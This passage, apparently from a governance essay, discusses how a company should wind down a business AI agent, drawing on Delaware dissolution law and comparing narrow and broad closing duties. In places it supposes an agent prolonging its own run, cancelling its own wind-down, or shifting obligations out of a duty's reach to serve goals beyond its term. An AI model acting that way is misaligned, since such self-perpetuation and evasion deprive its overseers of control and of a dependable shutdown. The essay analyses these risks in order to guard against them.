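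An independent closer of agents would probably want similar terms. If a closer could lose its own money over a subagent that no reasonable search would have found, it would charge a lot or refuse the work. Complete protection would also be a mistake, because a closer with nothing to lose could sign off the agent's list without reading it. Delaware compromises by protecting people who followed the procedure, which seems a reasonable starting point here.

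### Harm to others, delay and distant effects

Closing can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as the subsidiary's director and the manufacturer's second shift, who could lose their jobs. A rule that required companies to undo whatever their agents had done would make agents risky to deal with, and careful firms might refuse to sign anything with them.

This is a strong argument against automatic unwinding, but a weaker one against a duty that lets the wholesaler transfer an item or leave it alone. How early people learn about the risk also matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* would have the parties agree on notice before anything goes wrong, and a manufacturer that knows from the start that the contract may end with the agent's term can take that into account when deciding whether to hire permanent staff. Early notice doesn't help people who have already relied on the agent, and the wholesaler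 may simply have to pay them.

A second worry is that an agent could use the wind-down to get more power and time, since closing requires some of both. An agent with the power to cancel contracts could cancel the wrong ones. It could also prolong the work. Suppose the wholesaler keeps the agent on, at $6,000 a month, until every item is settled. An agent that wanted to keep running would only have to find another item each month.

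A dissolved Delaware company has three years to wind down and has to ask a court for more time. During that period it can also cancel its dissolution, under section 311 of the Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*. This is fairly safe because the company's owners have to agree, but an agent should not be able to cancel its own wind-down. The agent's closing period should have a fixed end that only a manager can extend, and anything unfinished on day 90 should go to a named employee. During those 90 days, the agent should only answer questions and suggest steps for somebody else to carry out.

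A fixed end date will leave some items half done. The wholesaler might still be negotiating with the landlord on day 90, for example. But the negotiation doesn't need the agent, and a slower settlement is a small drawback compared with the benefit of being sure that the agent has stopped.

It is also hard to say how far the agent's effects extend. Suppose that introducing the pump maker to the bearings manufacturer raised the chance that they would trade directly by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, and that direct trade raised the chance that the manufacturer would open a local depot by another 40 points. If the introduction mattered only through the trade, it raised the chance of a depot by 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. One more step of the same strength brings the figure down to 6.4 points, which is too small for anyone to sensibly call the result the agent's doing.

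But counting steps would be a poor way to decide where the duty stops. The machine builder's 200 customers are two steps from the agent, but the wrong figure reached them unchanged in a printed manual. That link is far stronger than the one between the pump maker and the depot. Delaware's test for future claims avoids this problem because it depends on what known facts make likely within a set number of years. The wholesaler could likewise act only on effects that its records or a reasonable search reveal and that are likely to matter within, say, five years.

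Finally, the wholesaler may want to keep what the agent gained. It paid for a year of work and is entitled to full shelves, a reliable supplier and buyers who trust "Parts Desk". Removing these in the wind-down would be a form of offsetting, with the agent cancelling its own useful work. The wholesaler can choose to leave them in place, provided this deprives nobody else of something they are owed. It can decide to live with its own exclusivity clause, but it has a weaker right to leave a small supplier off the approved list because of the agent's wrong score, just to save the afternoon it would take to correct it.

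### A narrow duty and a broad one

These objections apply much less to a narrow duty than to a broad one. A narrow duty would require the wholesaler to end everything that the agent's side could still steer, assign each remaining obligation to a named person, and tell people what they need to know. A broad duty would also require the wholesaler to reduce the lasting effects that it never asked for, for instance by renegotiating the exclusivity clause, restoring the small supplier and replacing rules that nobody understands.

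The first argument for the narrow duty is that someone can check it. They can test whether an old credential still works and see whether the bearings contract has a named manager. They don't have to estimate what the year would have been like without the agent. The closer needs little power and a few weeks, which leaves less room for delay or abuse, and other companies can rely on their contracts. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents that deliver services, uses the same dividing line: revocation should block new uses of an agent's authority, but it does not erase a purchase or promise that someone has already accepted.

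A narrow duty also leaves the wholesaler free to repair whatever is worth repairing. The wholesaler doesn't need a rule requiring it to cut the bearings commitment if doing so saves more than it costs.

The first argument for the broad duty is that the narrow one ends only the three subagents and leaves the exclusivity clause and the price file in place, which could cost the wholesaler far more. Like any partial duty, the narrow duty also gives an agent with a goal beyond its term a reason to convert what the duty covers into what it doesn't. The agent would gain less by doing this if the wholesaler also had to repair unwanted contracts, although someone would first have to notice the conversion.

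The broad duty matters most to people outside the company. The wholesaler has its own reasons to renegotiate an expensive contract, but it gains almost nothing by restoring a small supplier or correcting a wrong figure in someone else's manual. A company that knew it would have to pay for such repairs might also supervise its agent better during the year. Delaware law similarly requires a closing company to set money aside for people who don't yet know they have a claim.

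Each duty has a typical way of failing. A company under the narrow duty could file a perfect list, assign every bad contract to a manager with no budget to change it, and truthfully say it had done everything required. Under the broad duty, the company could argue for years about which effects anyone had wanted, while the agent remained available to explain them.

The two can work together if the repairs have limits. Every principal would have the narrow duty, and would also have to correct any mistake by an agent that, on the known facts, is likely to harm someone outside the company. At the wholesaler, that would cover the 200 customers with the wrong maintenance figure and the supplier with the wrong score, but leave the exclusivity clause to the company's judgement. The agent would still have a reason to sign long contracts in month nine, and only the approval rules that apply during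 the term could do much to prevent that.
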